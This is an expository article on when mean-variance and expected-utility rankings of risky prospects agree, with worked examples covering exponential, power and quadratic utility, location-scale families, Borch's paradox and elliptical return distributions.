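# When mean-variance and expected-utility rankings agree: exponential and power utility across return distributions

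## What do the two rankings say, and what counts as agreement?

Expected-utility theory and mean-variance analysis are the two standard methods of ranking risky prospects in economics and finance. An expected-utility ranking starts from a person's utility function, which assigns a number to each amount of money, and orders prospects by the probability-weighted average of those numbers. A mean-variance ranking uses only each prospect's average payoff and spread. The two methods often produce the same order, but they can also produce opposite orders, even when one prospect looks clearly better on average payoff and spread.

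A standard example, which textbooks usually credit to Giora Hanoch and Haim Levy, compares two prospects. X pays 1 with probability 0.8 and 100 with probability 0.2. Y pays 10 with probability 0.99 and 1,000 with probability 0.01.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20.8 | 19.9 |
| Variance | 1,568 | 9,703 |
| Sure amount of equal value to a person with log utility | 2.5 | 10.5 |

X has the higher mean and the lower variance, yet a person whose utility is the natural logarithm of the payoff values Y about four times as highly. X has an 80% chance of paying only 1, while Y never pays less than 10. Y's rare prize of 1,000 accounts for 99% of its variance, even though nobody minds a deviation above the mean.

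Both methods took their modern form in the mid-twentieth century. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences obey a short list of axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility. *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility* (Johnstone and Lindley, 2013) lists five such axioms. Under one of them, independence, swapping one prospect for an equally good one inside a larger gamble leaves the gamble equally good. Harry Markowitz introduced mean-variance analysis in 1952 as a way to choose portfolios, though Bruno de Finetti had published a similar model in Italian in 1940. In 1958 James Tobin used mean and standard deviation to explain why people hold cash alongside riskier assets. Markowitz saw no inevitable connection between the two methods and devoted his 1990 Nobel lecture to comparing them empirically.

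### Lotteries, utility and certainty equivalents

A lottery is a risky prospect, such as a share portfolio or a raffle ticket, described by the probability distribution of its payoff or return. Its mean is the probability-weighted average outcome. Its variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which measures spread in the same units as the payoff.

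Expected utility is the probability-weighted average of a utility function u over the lottery's outcomes. With log utility, it is 0.8 × ln 1 + 0.2 × ln 100 ≈ 0.92 for X and 2.35 for Y. These numbers mean nothing on their own, because adding a constant to u or multiplying it by a positive number can change expected utilities but never changes a ranking. The certainty equivalent expresses expected utility as an amount of money, the sure amount that a person values exactly as much as the lottery. For log utility, it is e raised to the power of the expected utility, which is about 2.5 for X and 10.5 for Y.

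Economists usually assume that people are risk averse, meaning that u rises with money but each extra unit adds less than the one before. This makes u concave, so the certainty equivalent of a risky lottery lies below its mean. The gap is large for X, whose mean is 20.8.

### Exponential and power utility

Most work on this subject uses two families of utility function, exponential and power. Exponential utility is u(x) = −exp(−a x), with a > 0. The parameter a is the coefficient of absolute risk aversion, −u″(x)/u′(x), which is the same at every x. Someone with this utility function would pay the same amount to avoid a given dollar gamble whether rich or poor.

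A larger a means more risk aversion, but a alone does not determine how much the utility curve bends over a particular lottery's outcomes. Its value also depends on the units of the payoffs, so a person with a = 0.02 for payoffs in dollars has a = 0.0002 for payoffs in cents. Multiplying a by the lottery's standard deviation removes the units. The value of an extra dollar is proportional to exp(−a x), so an extra dollar at one standard deviation below the mean is worth exp(2 × a × standard deviation) times as much as an extra dollar at one standard deviation above it. When the product of a and the standard deviation is 0.1, this ratio is 1.2 and the curve is close to a straight line over that range. The ratio is 7.4 when the product is 1, and 55 when it is 2.

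For an investor with a = 5 on returns written as fractions, the product of a and the standard deviation of returns is 1 over a year in which the standard deviation is 0.2, but 0.05 over a day in which it is 0.01. Over that day, the investor is nearly indifferent to risk.

The X and Y example behaves the same way. At a = 0.01, a person with exponential utility has certainty equivalents of 14.4 for X and 11.0 for Y, which matches the mean-variance order. At a = 0.05, they are 5.4 and 10.2, which reverses it. The order reverses just below a = 0.02, where the product is about 0.8 for X and 2 for Y.

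Power utility is u(w) = w^(1−g)/(1−g) on positive wealth w, with constant relative risk aversion g. Log utility is the case g = 1. *Optimal Diversification and Leverage in a Utility-Based Portfolio Allocation Approach* (2025) uses a variant, (w^(1−g) − 1)/(1−g). The extra constant doesn't change any ranking, and it makes the formula approach ln w as g approaches 1. The parameter g has no units. Doubling wealth divides the value of an extra dollar by 2^g at any starting point, so multiplying all payoffs by a hundred doesn't change the ranking. In the X and Y example, everyone with g above about 0.2 prefers Y, so even slight curvature reverses the mean-variance order.

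### Dominance and the score

"Mean-variance ranking" can refer to two different things, and much confusion about agreement comes from mixing them up.

Under mean-variance dominance, one lottery dominates another if it has at least as high a mean and no higher a variance, with one of the two strictly better. Stanford University's *Mean/Variance Efficiency* defines an efficient strategy as one that no other strategy dominates, and warns that some utility-maximising choices will be inefficient unless a quadratic function approximates utility well. Dominance leaves many pairs unranked. For example, a share fund with a mean return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20% has a higher mean but also a higher variance than a bond fund with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, so neither dominates.

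The other is the mean-variance score, which is the mean minus (k/2) times the variance for some fixed k. It ranks every pair, because any two numbers can be compared. The bond fund scores 0.05 − 0.005k and the share fund 0.08 − 0.02k, so the share fund ranks higher when k is below 2 and the bond fund when k is above 2. The means and variances alone don't determine which k to use.

Setting aside lotteries with identical mean and variance, one lottery dominates another exactly when it scores at least as high for every positive trade-off coefficient k. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński (1999), in *From stochastic dominance to mean-risk models*, note that dominance implies these scores, whatever the measure of risk. Conversely, if one lottery scores at least as high as another for every k, letting k approach zero shows that its mean is no lower, and letting k grow without bound shows that its variance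 is no higher.

Mean-variance utility assumes that lotteries with the same mean and variance are equally desirable, as *Mean-Variance Utility* (2015) puts it. This is a limitation because expected utility can rank such lotteries differently. For example, a lottery that pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing has mean 1 and variance 9, as does one that loses 8 with probability 0.1 and otherwise pays 2. The two tie at every k, but a person with exponential utility and a = 0.1 prefers the first, valuing them at 0.65 and 0.41.

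The score can also go wrong in a more basic way. Johnstone and Lindley use two tickets to illustrate an argument by the Norwegian insurance theorist Karl Borch. Ticket A pays 25 or −5 on a fair coin toss, and ticket B pays 45 or −5. Anyone who likes money prefers B, which pays either the same as A or 20 more. But B has mean 20 and variance 625 against A's 10 and 225, so mean-variance dominance doesn't rank the pair, and the score puts A first for any k above 0.05. Borch concluded in 1969 that mean-variance indifference curves cannot exist at all. Johnstone and Lindley think that conclusion is too strong. Their narrower reading, which seems right, is that nobody can sensibly be indifferent between *all* pairs of lotteries with two given sets of means and variances, though the two lotteries in a particular pair may well be equally good.

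### Two further ideas: stochastic dominance and location-scale families

Second-order stochastic dominance compares lotteries for all risk-averse people at once, which is faster than testing one utility function at a time. One lottery dominates another in this sense if everyone with an increasing concave utility function weakly prefers it. For example, a coin toss for 4 or 6 dominates a coin toss for 2 or 8 because both have a mean of 5 and the second only adds noise.

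Ogryczak and Ruszczyński give an equivalent test that needs no utility functions. It compares the average amounts by which two lotteries fall short of a target, counting zero whenever the payoff reaches the target. The dominant lottery is the one whose average shortfall is no larger than the other's at every target. For a target of 6, the toss for 4 or 6 falls short by 1 on average and the toss for 2 or 8 by 2. Neither X nor Y dominates the other, because X has the larger average shortfall at a target of 10 (7.2 against 0) and Y has the larger at a target of 100 (89.1 against 79.2). This is why a person with mild risk aversion can take X while a person with log utility takes Y.

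At equal means, a lottery with lower variance does not always second-order dominate the other. *Stochastic Dominance* (2007), a set of Princeton University lecture notes, gives a counterexample. One lottery pays 0, 2, 4 or 6 with equal chances, and the other pays 0.1, 3 or 5.9 with equal chances. Both have mean 3, and the variances are 5.0 and 5.6. A person who gets two units of utility from each dollar up to 3 and one from each dollar above 3 is risk averse, yet gets an expected utility of 5.000 from the low-variance lottery and 5.033 from the high-variance one. With equal means, this person's expected utility depends on the average absolute distance from 3, which is smaller for the second lottery (1.93 against 2). Variance squares the distances and so gives extra weight to the largest. Exponential utility produces the same reversal, but only once a passes about 2.85, where a times the standard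 deviation is above 6. This is extreme risk aversion, so the counterexample matters more for the general principle than for people with moderate exponential utility.

A risk-averse person may prefer a lottery with a much lower mean even when the variances are equal. *A lattice approach to the Beta distribution induced by stochastic dominance* (2021) compares two lotteries from the Beta family, with payoffs between 0 and 1. Both have variance 0.07, their means are 0.35 and 0.92, and neither second-order dominates the other. For a lottery with mean 0.92 on that interval, 0.07 is close to the largest possible variance, so almost all the probability is near the two ends, with roughly an 8% chance of a payoff near zero. Someone with a strong enough fear of ending up with almost nothing will choose the lottery with mean 0.35.

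Several economists reached this point at about the same time. *story mean preserving spread*, a web page on the history of the idea, lists four overlapping papers from 1969 and 1970, including Hanoch and Levy's and Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz's *Increasing Risk*. *Increasing Risk* proposes a definition of "riskier" that is not equivalent to "higher variance" and argues that it is better.

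The other idea is the location-scale family, all the distributions you can get by shifting and stretching a single distribution. Fair coin tosses form one such family. Stretching a toss for −1 or 1 by 15 and then shifting it by 10 gives Borch's ticket A, and stretching it by 25 and then shifting it by 20 gives ticket B. The normal distributions form another family. X and Y do not belong to the same family, because no shifting or stretching can turn an 80–20 split into a 99–1 split. Within a single family, expected utility depends only on the shift and the stretch, so these families are the natural place to look for agreement between the two methods.

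### What it means to agree

With dominance and the score kept apart, there are two matching questions to ask about any person and any set of lotteries.

The dominance question is whether the person prefers one lottery in the set to another whenever the first has mean-variance dominance over the second. The score question is whether there is a single k for which the score ranks every pair in the set as the person does. If the answer to the score question is yes for some positive k, the answer to the dominance question is also yes, because a dominant lottery has the higher score at every positive k. But a person can follow dominance without matching the score at any single k. Suppose someone demands an extra 0.05 of mean return to accept a standard deviation of 0.1, and an extra 0.10 to accept 0.2. This person always follows dominance, but the first demand corresponds to k = 10 and the second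 to k = 5, so no single k reproduces the order.

Among fair coin tosses, every risk-averse person follows dominance. Yet the score with k = 0.06 ranks ticket A above ticket B, although everyone who prefers more money would choose B. So mean-variance can agree with expected utility on a set of lotteries in the dominance sense but disagree on the same set in the score sense.

Perfect agreement is a demanding standard, and a researcher may care more about how often the two methods agree. The rate of agreement is the share of pairs of lotteries, drawn by a stated procedure, that both methods order the same way. The procedure matters as much as the utility function, because a sample full of pairs with large gaps in mean and variance will contain many on which the methods easily agree. The rate also depends on how one treats unranked pairs. Suppose dominance ranks 50 pairs out of 100, and the person's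 preference matches it in 48 of them. The rate is 96% if one leaves out the unranked pairs and 48% if one counts them as failures. The score avoids this problem because it ranks every pair, but its rate depends on k. If an investor's choices fit k = 1 perfectly, scoring the two funds above with k = 3 would still record a disagreement, caused by the wrong k.

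## When must they agree for every risk-averse person?

When all returns belong to a single location-scale family, every risk-averse person follows mean-variance dominance. Hans-Werner Sinn published this result in 1983 and Jack Meyer in 1987. Rothschild and Stiglitz had mentioned the condition in passing in 1970. Meanwhile, many economists assumed that mean-variance analysis fitted expected utility only if utility was quadratic or returns were normal. The location-scale condition is far weaker than normality, and the proof that it suffices is short.

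### The location-scale theorem

Meyer, in *Two Moment Decision Models and Expected Utility Maximization*, states the condition in terms of one random variable X with mean 0 and variance 1. Every lottery on offer must have the same distribution as m + sX, where m is the lottery's mean and s is its standard deviation, which must be positive. X can be lopsided, bounded or double-peaked. The lotteries don't have to move together, so shares in two unrelated companies can both qualify.

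For any increasing concave utility function u, let V(s, m) be the expected utility of m + sX. Every lottery uses the same X, so V can differ between lotteries only through s and m.

For a given s, a higher m is better, because m + sX then pays more whatever value X takes.

For a given m, a lower s is at least as good. Let s₁ be smaller than s₂ and let t = s₁/s₂. Then

m + s₁X = (1 − t)m + t(m + s₂X)

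For every value of X, the less spread-out lottery pays a weighted average of the sure amount m and the payoff of the more spread-out lottery. Since u is concave, the utility of that average is at least the average of the two utilities. Taking expectations gives

V(s₁, m) ≥ (1 − t)u(m) + tV(s₂, m)

A risk-averse person likes a sure m at least as much as any lottery with mean m. This means u(m) ≥ V(s₂, m), so the right-hand side is at least V(s₂, m).

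Now suppose lottery 1 mean-variance dominates lottery 2, so that m₁ ≥ m₂ and s₁ ≤ s₂. Neither a higher mean nor a smaller spread makes the person worse off, so V(s₁, m₁) ≥ V(s₂, m₂). This holds for every increasing, concave u, so lottery 1 second-order stochastically dominates lottery 2.

Many economic models meet the condition because the outcome is a linear function of a single random quantity. In Tobin's 1958 model, an investor with wealth w puts a share q into one risky asset with return r and keeps the rest in cash. Final wealth is w(1 + qr), so every choice of q shifts and stretches the same r, whatever its distribution. In Agnar Sandmo's 1971 model, a firm chooses its output before it knows the price, and profit is a linear function of that price. A contract that caps losses, such as an option or an insurance policy with a deductible, breaks the condition because it makes the outcome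 nonlinear.

### The shape of the indifference curves

An indifference curve joins all the pairs of s and m that a person values equally. Its slope is the extra mean that the person requires per unit of extra standard deviation. Holding V constant gives

slope = −E[X u′(m + sX)] / E[u′(m + sX)]

where E stands for the average over X and u′ is the value of an extra dollar. The slope is therefore an average of −X that weights each outcome by what an extra dollar is worth there. Risk-averse people value dollars most in bad outcomes, where −X is positive, so their slope is positive. Sinn (1990), in *Expected Utility, μ-σ Preferences, and Linear Distribution Classes*, points out that the curves start flat. At s = 0 every outcome has the same weight, and X averages zero.

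The curves also bend upwards, so each further unit of standard deviation calls for more extra mean than the last. Tobin had shown this for quadratic utility with normal returns. Wong (2006), in *Stochastic Dominance Theory for Location-Scale Family*, proves it for any risk-averse person and any location-scale family. Along an indifference curve m is a function of s, and E[u(m + sX)] stays constant. Differentiating that constant twice with respect to s gives

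m″ = −E[u″(m + sX)(m′ + X)²] / E[u′(m + sX)]

Concavity makes u″ negative or zero, the squared term is never negative and the denominator is positive. Hence m″ cannot be negative.

If the mean rises while s stays fixed, the slope of an indifference curve falls when absolute risk aversion decreases with wealth. The slope stays the same when absolute risk aversion is constant, so a person with exponential utility has indifference curves that are vertical copies of one another. Sinn shows that if s rises while the mean stays fixed, the slope rises whenever absolute risk aversion is constant or decreasing. One passage in *The Two-Moment Decision Model with Additive Risks* (Guo, Wagener and colleagues, 2017) gives the opposite sign for the decreasing case. That cannot be right, because an indifference curve could then not bend upwards, as Wong's formula requires.

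These results do not make the curves match those of a mean-variance score, whose slope, ks, grows without limit as s increases. For a person with exponential utility facing a fair coin toss that pays m + s or m − s, the formula gives a slope of tanh(as), which approaches 1 as s grows. With a = 1, the person's certainty equivalent is m − 0.434 when s = 1 and m − 2.309 when s = 3. Matching these values requires k = 0.87 for the small toss and k = 0.51 for the large one, so no single k fits both.

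### Pairs that dominance leaves unranked

Under the theorem, risk-averse people can also all agree about some pairs that dominance leaves unranked, as Wong shows with a bounded family. Let X now be uniform between 0 and 1, and compare it with 1 + 2X, which belongs to the same family. Everyone who likes money prefers 1 + 2X, because it always pays at least 1 and X never pays more than 1.

| | X | 1 + 2X |
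|---|---|---|
| Range of payoffs | 0 to 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 2 |
| Variance | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| Score | 0.5 − k/24 | 2 − k/6 |

Dominance cannot rank X and 1 + 2X, because 1 + 2X has both the higher mean and the higher variance. X has the higher score when k is above 12.

The slope is an average of −X, which cannot exceed the largest value of −X, so the worst outcome limits the slope. A uniform variable rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1 is never below −1.73, so no risk-averse person requires more than 1.73 units of extra mean per unit of extra standard deviation. If X is instead uniform on [0, 1], moving from X to 1 + 2X adds 1.5 to the mean and only 0.29 to the standard deviation, or about 5.2 per unit, which is more than any risk-averse person requires. A score with a large k goes wrong because its indifference curves are steeper than any risk-averse person's could be on this family.

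Two lotteries in the same family are straight lines when plotted against X, so a quick test for such pairs is whether the lines cross at a value X can take. The lines X and 1 + 2X meet at X = −1, which X never takes, so one line is above the other across X's whole range. Haim Levy based a test on this crossing point in 1989, and Wong's example is partly a correction to Levy's wording.

If X has no lower limit, as with the normal distribution, it can always fall below the point where the lines cross. Below that point the more spread-out lottery pays less, so its average shortfall is larger for low enough targets and it cannot second-order dominate the other. The lottery with the lower mean also cannot dominate. In such families, mean-variance dominance and second-order stochastic dominance are therefore equivalent, and risk-averse people disagree about every unranked pair.

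### Two parameters are not enough

Normal distributions have two parameters, and Tobin conjectured that the rankings would agree for any two-parameter family. Framstad (2011), in *Portfolio Separation with α-symmetric and Pseudo-isotropic Distributions*, credits Paul Samuelson, Borch and Martin Feldstein with counterexamples. Feldstein used lognormal returns, which have two parameters but do not form a location-scale family.

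Meyer reports a more extreme case from Rothschild and Stiglitz, a two-parameter family in which risk-averse people prefer more variance at the same mean. This can be true only of some risk-averse people, since a person with quadratic utility never has that preference. Another such family consists of lotteries that pay m + s³ with probability 1/(1 + s⁴) and m − 1/s otherwise. Each lottery has mean m and standard deviation s, so these two numbers identify it completely.

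With s = 1 the lottery is a fair toss for m + 1 or m − 1. With s = 3 it pays m + 27 with probability 1/82 and otherwise m − 0.33. Someone with exponential utility and a = 1 values the toss at m − 0.43 and the other lottery at m − 0.32, and so prefers the second although its variance is nine times as large. Raising s here makes the likely loss smaller, and the added variance comes from a rare, large gain. In a location-scale family, a larger s stretches losses and gains alike, and the proof depends on this when it compares s₁ with s₂.

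### Quadratic utility

The other way to secure agreement is to restrict the person and leave the lotteries free. Suppose utility is u(x) = 2cx − x² for some positive c. The average of x² is the squared mean plus the variance, so expected utility is

2cm − m² − s²

which depends on the mean and variance alone, whatever the lottery's distribution. Quadratic utility is therefore sufficient.

David Baron proved in 1977 that it is also necessary if lotteries are unrestricted. A short argument shows why. Let P pay 0 with probability 1/4 and 2 with probability 3/4. Let Q pay 1 with probability 3/4 and 3 with probability 1/4. Both have mean 1.5 and variance 0.75, so any ranking by mean and variance ties them. Expected utility ties them only if

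u(3) − 3u(2) + 3u(1) − u(0) = 0

The same must hold for every starting point and every spacing between the four payoffs. The only continuous functions that meet all these conditions are quadratics and straight lines. Exponential utility fails them, since with a = 1 it values P at 1.05 and Q at 1.24.

Markowitz suggested the result in 1959. Earlier proofs, including Baron's, assumed that someone indifferent between two lotteries is also indifferent between either one and a random draw between them. *Elementary proof that mean-variance implies quadratic utility* (Johnstone and Lindley, 2011) does not use that assumption.

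Quadratic utility has a serious defect called satiation: it peaks at x = c and falls beyond it. A person with c = 35 gets the same utility from 60 as from 10, so a fair toss for 0 or 60 is worth no more to this person than a fair toss for 0 or 10. Textbooks sometimes require only that the mean lie below c, but the toss for 0 or 60 has mean 30 and meets that condition. Johnstone and Lindley conclude that no lottery may have a possible payoff above c, which excludes every normal distribution.

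Under quadratic utility, absolute risk aversion is 1/(c − x), which rises with wealth, so people put fewer dollars at risk as they grow richer. Quadratic utility does not justify a score with a fixed k either. Its indifference curves are arcs of circles with slope s/(c − m), so the matching k is 1/(c − m), which changes with the mean.

### Borch's paradox and its replies

Borch's tickets, which pay 25 or −5 and 45 or −5 on a fair toss, come from a general recipe. Take two pairs of mean and standard deviation, (m₁, s₁) and (m₂, s₂), between which someone claims to be indifferent, with both numbers larger in the second pair. Draw a straight line through the two points, with the mean on the vertical axis, and let x be the height at which the line meets s = 0. Both of Borch's lotteries pay x when they lose, and both win with probability

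p = (m₂ − m₁)² / [(m₂ − m₁)² + (s₂ − s₁)²]

The prizes are m₁ + s₁(s₂ − s₁)/(m₂ − m₁) and m₂ + s₂(s₂ − s₁)/(m₂ − m₁). Means of 10 and 20 with standard deviations of 15 and 25 give x = −5, p = 0.5 and prizes of 25 and 45. Any two lotteries built this way differ only in the prize, as the tickets do.

The recipe works because of the ceiling on slopes. Both lotteries belong to the location-scale family of two-outcome lotteries with winning probability p, and Borch's choice of p makes that family's ceiling equal to the slope of the line. For fair tosses, the ceiling is 1 and the tickets lie on a line of slope 1. For any indifference curve, Borch can find a family for which it is too steep. His conclusion was too strong because the same curve can still be right for another family.

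Levy and Marshall Sarnat replied in 1969 that a higher mean and a higher variance are necessary, but not sufficient, for a risk-averse person to be indifferent between two different lotteries. They proposed first discarding any lottery that everyone who likes money would reject in favour of another, and only then comparing means and variances. This removes Borch's ticket A and Wong's X, but it requires knowing the full distributions, which mean-variance analysis was meant to avoid. It also doesn't resolve the Hanoch–Levy example, since people who like money can disagree about that pair.

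Baron replied that Borch's imaginary person has quadratic utility. Someone indifferent between all lotteries with these two sets of means and variances must value 25 and 45 equally, so their satiation point is 35. If no lottery can pay more than 35, ticket B is ruled out and the paradox disappears. Mean-variance analysis is then logically consistent, but only for a utility function that few people would accept as their own.

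John Chipman and Baron also offered a defence that doesn't need quadratic utility, which is to admit only normal lotteries. The obvious objection is that a coin toss between two normal lotteries is not itself normal, so someone can always step outside the class by tossing a coin. Their answer is that no risk-averse investor would want to. Instead of tossing a coin between assets A and B, the investor can hold half of each, and concavity gives

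u(½A + ½B) ≥ ½u(A) + ½u(B)

in every outcome. If A and B are jointly normal, the half-and-half portfolio is normal too.

The defence applies only if investors can divide assets freely, and it covers only the randomising that investors choose to do. If a company's value depends on a lawsuit, the distribution of that value is already a mixture of two distributions, and holding a portfolio does not undo that. Johnstone and Lindley suggest that an investor could reasonably see every share this way.

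Restricting attention to normal lotteries also limits which curves a person may draw. Chipman proved in 1973 that, for normal lotteries, V comes from a utility function only if

(1/s) ∂V/∂s = ∂²V/∂m²

with a limit on how fast utility may grow. At s = 0, V is just u, and the equation then fixes V at every other s. Textbooks that sketch any upward-bending curves and attribute them to a risk-averse investor ignore this.

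### Randomising between lotteries of equal mean

The score and exponential utility also differ on coin tosses between lotteries. The variance of a fair toss between two lotteries is the average of their variances plus a quarter of the squared difference in their means. If the means are equal, the last term is zero and the toss's score is the average of the two scores.

Blier-Wong, Lauzier and Van Oosten (2026), in *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents*, build a characterisation of the mean-variance score on this fact. They work with bounded losses, but their conditions translate directly into conditions on certainty equivalents:

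- Spreading out a lottery without changing its mean never raises its value.
- A sure amount is worth itself.
- Suppose two people divide two lotteries by a fair coin toss and can agree beforehand that whoever gets one of them pays the other a fixed sum. With the best choice of sum, each person values the arrangement at the average of the two lotteries' values.
- A fair coin toss between two lotteries of equal mean is worth at least the average of their values, with no payment needed.

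Blier-Wong and colleagues prove that the only valuations meeting all four conditions equal the mean minus a non-negative constant times the variance. This is the score with k equal to twice that constant.

Exponential utility meets the conditions on spread, sure amounts and side payments, but fails the one on equal means. Suppose a = 1 and two people toss a coin to decide who gets a sure 0 and who gets a fair toss for 1 or −1. The sure 0 is worth 0 and the fair toss is worth −0.434, which average −0.217, but a coin toss between them is worth −0.240. If whoever gets the sure 0 pays the other person 0.217, the coin toss is worth the average, −0.217. Under the mean-variance score, no payment is needed because the two means are already equal.

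Blier-Wong and colleagues show that the equal-mean condition conflicts with monotonicity, the requirement that a lottery paying at least as much in every outcome is worth at least as much, unless the person is risk neutral. Borch's tickets already illustrated this conflict for k above 0.05. If we replace the equal-mean condition with monotonicity and a requirement that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery never reverses their ranking, the result is either the certainty equivalent of exponential utility or plain expected value.

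Earlier characterisations separated the two less cleanly. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2020) assumed that the values of independent lotteries add up, but exponential certainty equivalents also have that property when lotteries are bounded. The 2026 result gives the clearest account of what the score assumes. It gives no reason to adopt the score, since most people would rather give up the equal-mean condition than monotonicity.

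### Portfolios of several risky assets

An investor who can combine risky assets also has to rank the resulting portfolios, whose distributions may fall outside the original family. Suppose two independent assets each pay a uniform amount between 0 and 1. A portfolio with half in each has a triangular distribution, which is not a shifted or stretched uniform distribution, so the location-scale theorem doesn't apply to a comparison of the portfolio with either asset. Meyer doubted that the location-scale condition would hold for two or more separate sources of randomness, except under very strict assumptions.

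The assets' joint distribution must ensure that portfolio returns all belong to one family of distributions, and elliptical distributions have this property. Owen and Rabinovitch's *On the Class of Elliptical Distributions and Their Applications* (1983) and Chamberlain's *A characterization of the distributions that imply mean-variance utility functions* (1983) brought them into portfolio theory. They are called elliptical because, for two assets with a joint density, the lines of equal density are ellipses.

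An elliptical vector of returns has the form

μ + R·A·U

where μ is the vector of mean returns and A is a fixed matrix. U is a random direction, equally likely to point anywhere, and R is a random length independent of U. A portfolio with weights w returns w·μ plus R times the dot product of U with a fixed vector, v = Aᵀw. Because U favours no direction, the distribution of that dot product depends on v only through its length |v|. The portfolio's return therefore has the same distribution as

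w·μ + |v|·R·U₁

where U₁ is the first coordinate of U. Every portfolio is a shift and a stretch of the same variable R·U₁, and if that variable has a finite variance the theorem covers all of them. Nelson (1990), in *Elliptical Symmetry and Mean Variance Portfolio Choice*, makes this link between Chamberlain's result and Meyer's explicit.

Different choices of R give different distributions in the class, including the multivariate normal and the fatter-tailed Student's t, and a constant R gives bounded returns. Every portfolio's return is symmetric about its mean, so the class excludes skewed returns. Guo and colleagues note that independent assets can be jointly elliptical only if they are normal. In the other distributions, the assets share the random length R, so large moves tend to come together even when the assets are uncorrelated.

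If a riskless asset is also available, all investors need only the same two holdings, the riskless asset and one fund of risky assets. Framstad argues that any two risky positions with the same stretch differ only in their mean, so everyone prefers the one with the higher mean. The position with the most excess return for a given stretch is then best for everyone, and people differ only in how much of it they hold. This argument does not require risk aversion.

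It is less clear whether returns *must* be elliptical. Nelson and Ndjeunga treat ellipticity as a requirement in *Elliptical Symmetry, Expected Utility, and Mean-Variance Analysis*, and *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) likewise describes Chamberlain's theorem as an exact characterisation. This view has good support, since Framstad notes that elliptical distributions are the only ones with finite variance for which every linear combination of the assets has the same shape.

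But *Weighted selection from elliptical distributions* (2026) notes that Chamberlain's main theorem covers every final wealth an investor could have when initial wealth can vary too. If initial wealth is fixed, the mean and variance can still determine the distributions of some returns that are not elliptical. Suppose every asset's expected return comes entirely from exposure to one skewed random factor, and the rest of its return is elliptical noise. A portfolio's mean then determines its exposure to the factor, and its variance determines the amount of noise. If sure cash is added, the mean no longer determines the exposure, because cash raises the mean without changing the exposure.

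Even where the link holds, the mean and variance only identify the distribution, as in the two-parameter families above. A portfolio with a higher mean and the same variance has more exposure to the factor, and a risk-averse person may reject it if the factor's long tail is on the loss side. Dominance can therefore fail even though expected utility depends only on the mean and variance.

Utility and returns can also be restricted together. Berk (1997), in *Necessary conditions for the CAPM*, derives the joint restrictions that yield the capital asset pricing model, which ties an asset's expected return to its covariance with the whole market. These restrictions are equivalent to the conditions under which investors' preferences depend only on mean and variance. The best-known pairing of utility and returns is exponential utility with normal returns.

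## How does exponential utility rank normal and Laplace returns?

With exponential utility, the score with k = a ranks normal lotteries exactly as the person does, for any a. Laplace lotteries are also symmetric but have more extreme outcomes. The person still follows dominance when choosing between them, but the score can rank the wrong lottery higher. Both results follow from a formula for the certainty equivalent.

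### The certainty equivalent and its cumulants

The utility of the certainty equivalent, CE, equals the lottery's expected utility:

−exp(−a·CE) = −E[exp(−aX)]

Solving for CE gives

CE = −(1/a) ln E[exp(−aX)]

Expanding the logarithm in powers of a shows which features of the distribution matter:

CE = mean − (a/2) variance + (a²/6) κ₃ − (a³/24) κ₄ + …

The coefficients κ₃, κ₄ and so on are the lottery's cumulants, a series of numbers that describe a distribution's shape. The first two cumulants are the mean and the variance. The third, κ₃, is the average cubed deviation from the mean, which is negative when the long tail is on the loss side. The fourth, κ₄, is the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean, minus three times the squared variance. The subtraction makes κ₄ zero for a normal distribution, positive for fatter tails and negative for thinner ones. *Beyond implied volatility*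 defines kurtosis as κ₄ divided by the fourth power of the standard deviation. This ratio has no units, and it is 0 for a normal distribution and 3 for a Laplace.

A fair coin toss that returns 1 or −1 has thin tails, with κ₄ = −2. For a person with a = 1, stopping the expansion at the variance gives a certainty equivalent of −0.5. Adding the fourth cumulant gives −0.417, and adding the sixth gives −0.439, compared with the exact value of −0.434. If the toss returns 3 or −3 instead, the successive terms for the same person are −4.5, +6.75 and −16.2, and the sum diverges, although the exact value is −2.309. The expansion is useful only when a times the standard deviation is small enough.

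For symmetric lotteries, all odd cumulants from the third onward are zero. Sornette, Simonetti and Andersen (1998), in *"Nonlinear" covariance matrix and portfolio theory for non-Gaussian multivariate distributions*, write expected exponential utility as a sum over the even cumulants and note that the variance term is much larger than the others when risk aversion a is small. They conclude that investors who simply minimise variance implicitly claim to have little risk aversion.

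In *The geometry of higher order modern portfolio theory* (2025), an investor also maximises a weighted sum of a portfolio's cumulants, but may choose the weights freely. With exponential utility, the parameter *a* alone determines every weight.

### Normal returns

For a normal lottery with mean m and standard deviation s, the average of exp(−aX) combines two exponents, one from the utility function and one from the bell curve. Completing the square gives

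−ax − (x − m)²/(2s²) = −am + a²s²/2 − (x − m + as²)²/(2s²)

The last term describes another bell curve, shifted to the left by as², and the area under it is the same as before. The average is therefore exp(−am + a²s²/2), and

CE = m − (a/2)s²

This is the score with k = a, so the two rankings agree on every pair of normal lotteries. With any other k, they disagree on some pairs. If k is larger than a, for example, the score ranks a sure zero above any normal lottery whose mean lies between (a/2)s² and (k/2)s², while the person prefers the lottery.

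*Portfolio Selection Under Exponential and Quadratic Utility* (Buccola, 1982) credits this formula to *The Introduction of Risk into a Programming Model* (Freund, 1956). *Portfolio Construction with Gaussian Mixture Returns and Exponential Utility via Convex Optimization* (Luxenberg and Boyd, 2022) suggests that Robert Merton was the first to notice the connection, in 1969, but Freund's paper is thirteen years older.

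Normal lotteries are the only risky ones for which the expansion stops at the variance. Józef Marcinkiewicz proved that a distribution with any non-zero cumulant beyond the second has infinitely many non-zero cumulants. For risky lotteries that aren't normal, the score with k = a is an approximation.

The exact result depends on taking the logarithm of *expected* utility. A common shortcut replaces the utility function with a quadratic that matches it near the mean, which gives different answers even when returns are normal. In *Good Approximation of Exponential Utility Function for Optimal Futures Hedging*, Guo, Lien and Wong (2015) consider a producer with a = 1 who can sell futures at 1.5 and whose output will sell at a normally distributed price with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. With exact exponential utility, the best plan is to sell futures for 0.5 units more than the output. The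 quadratic gives 0.586 units more, and a fourth-degree polynomial gives 0.504. They also prove that higher-degree polynomials keep approaching the exact answer from the same side.

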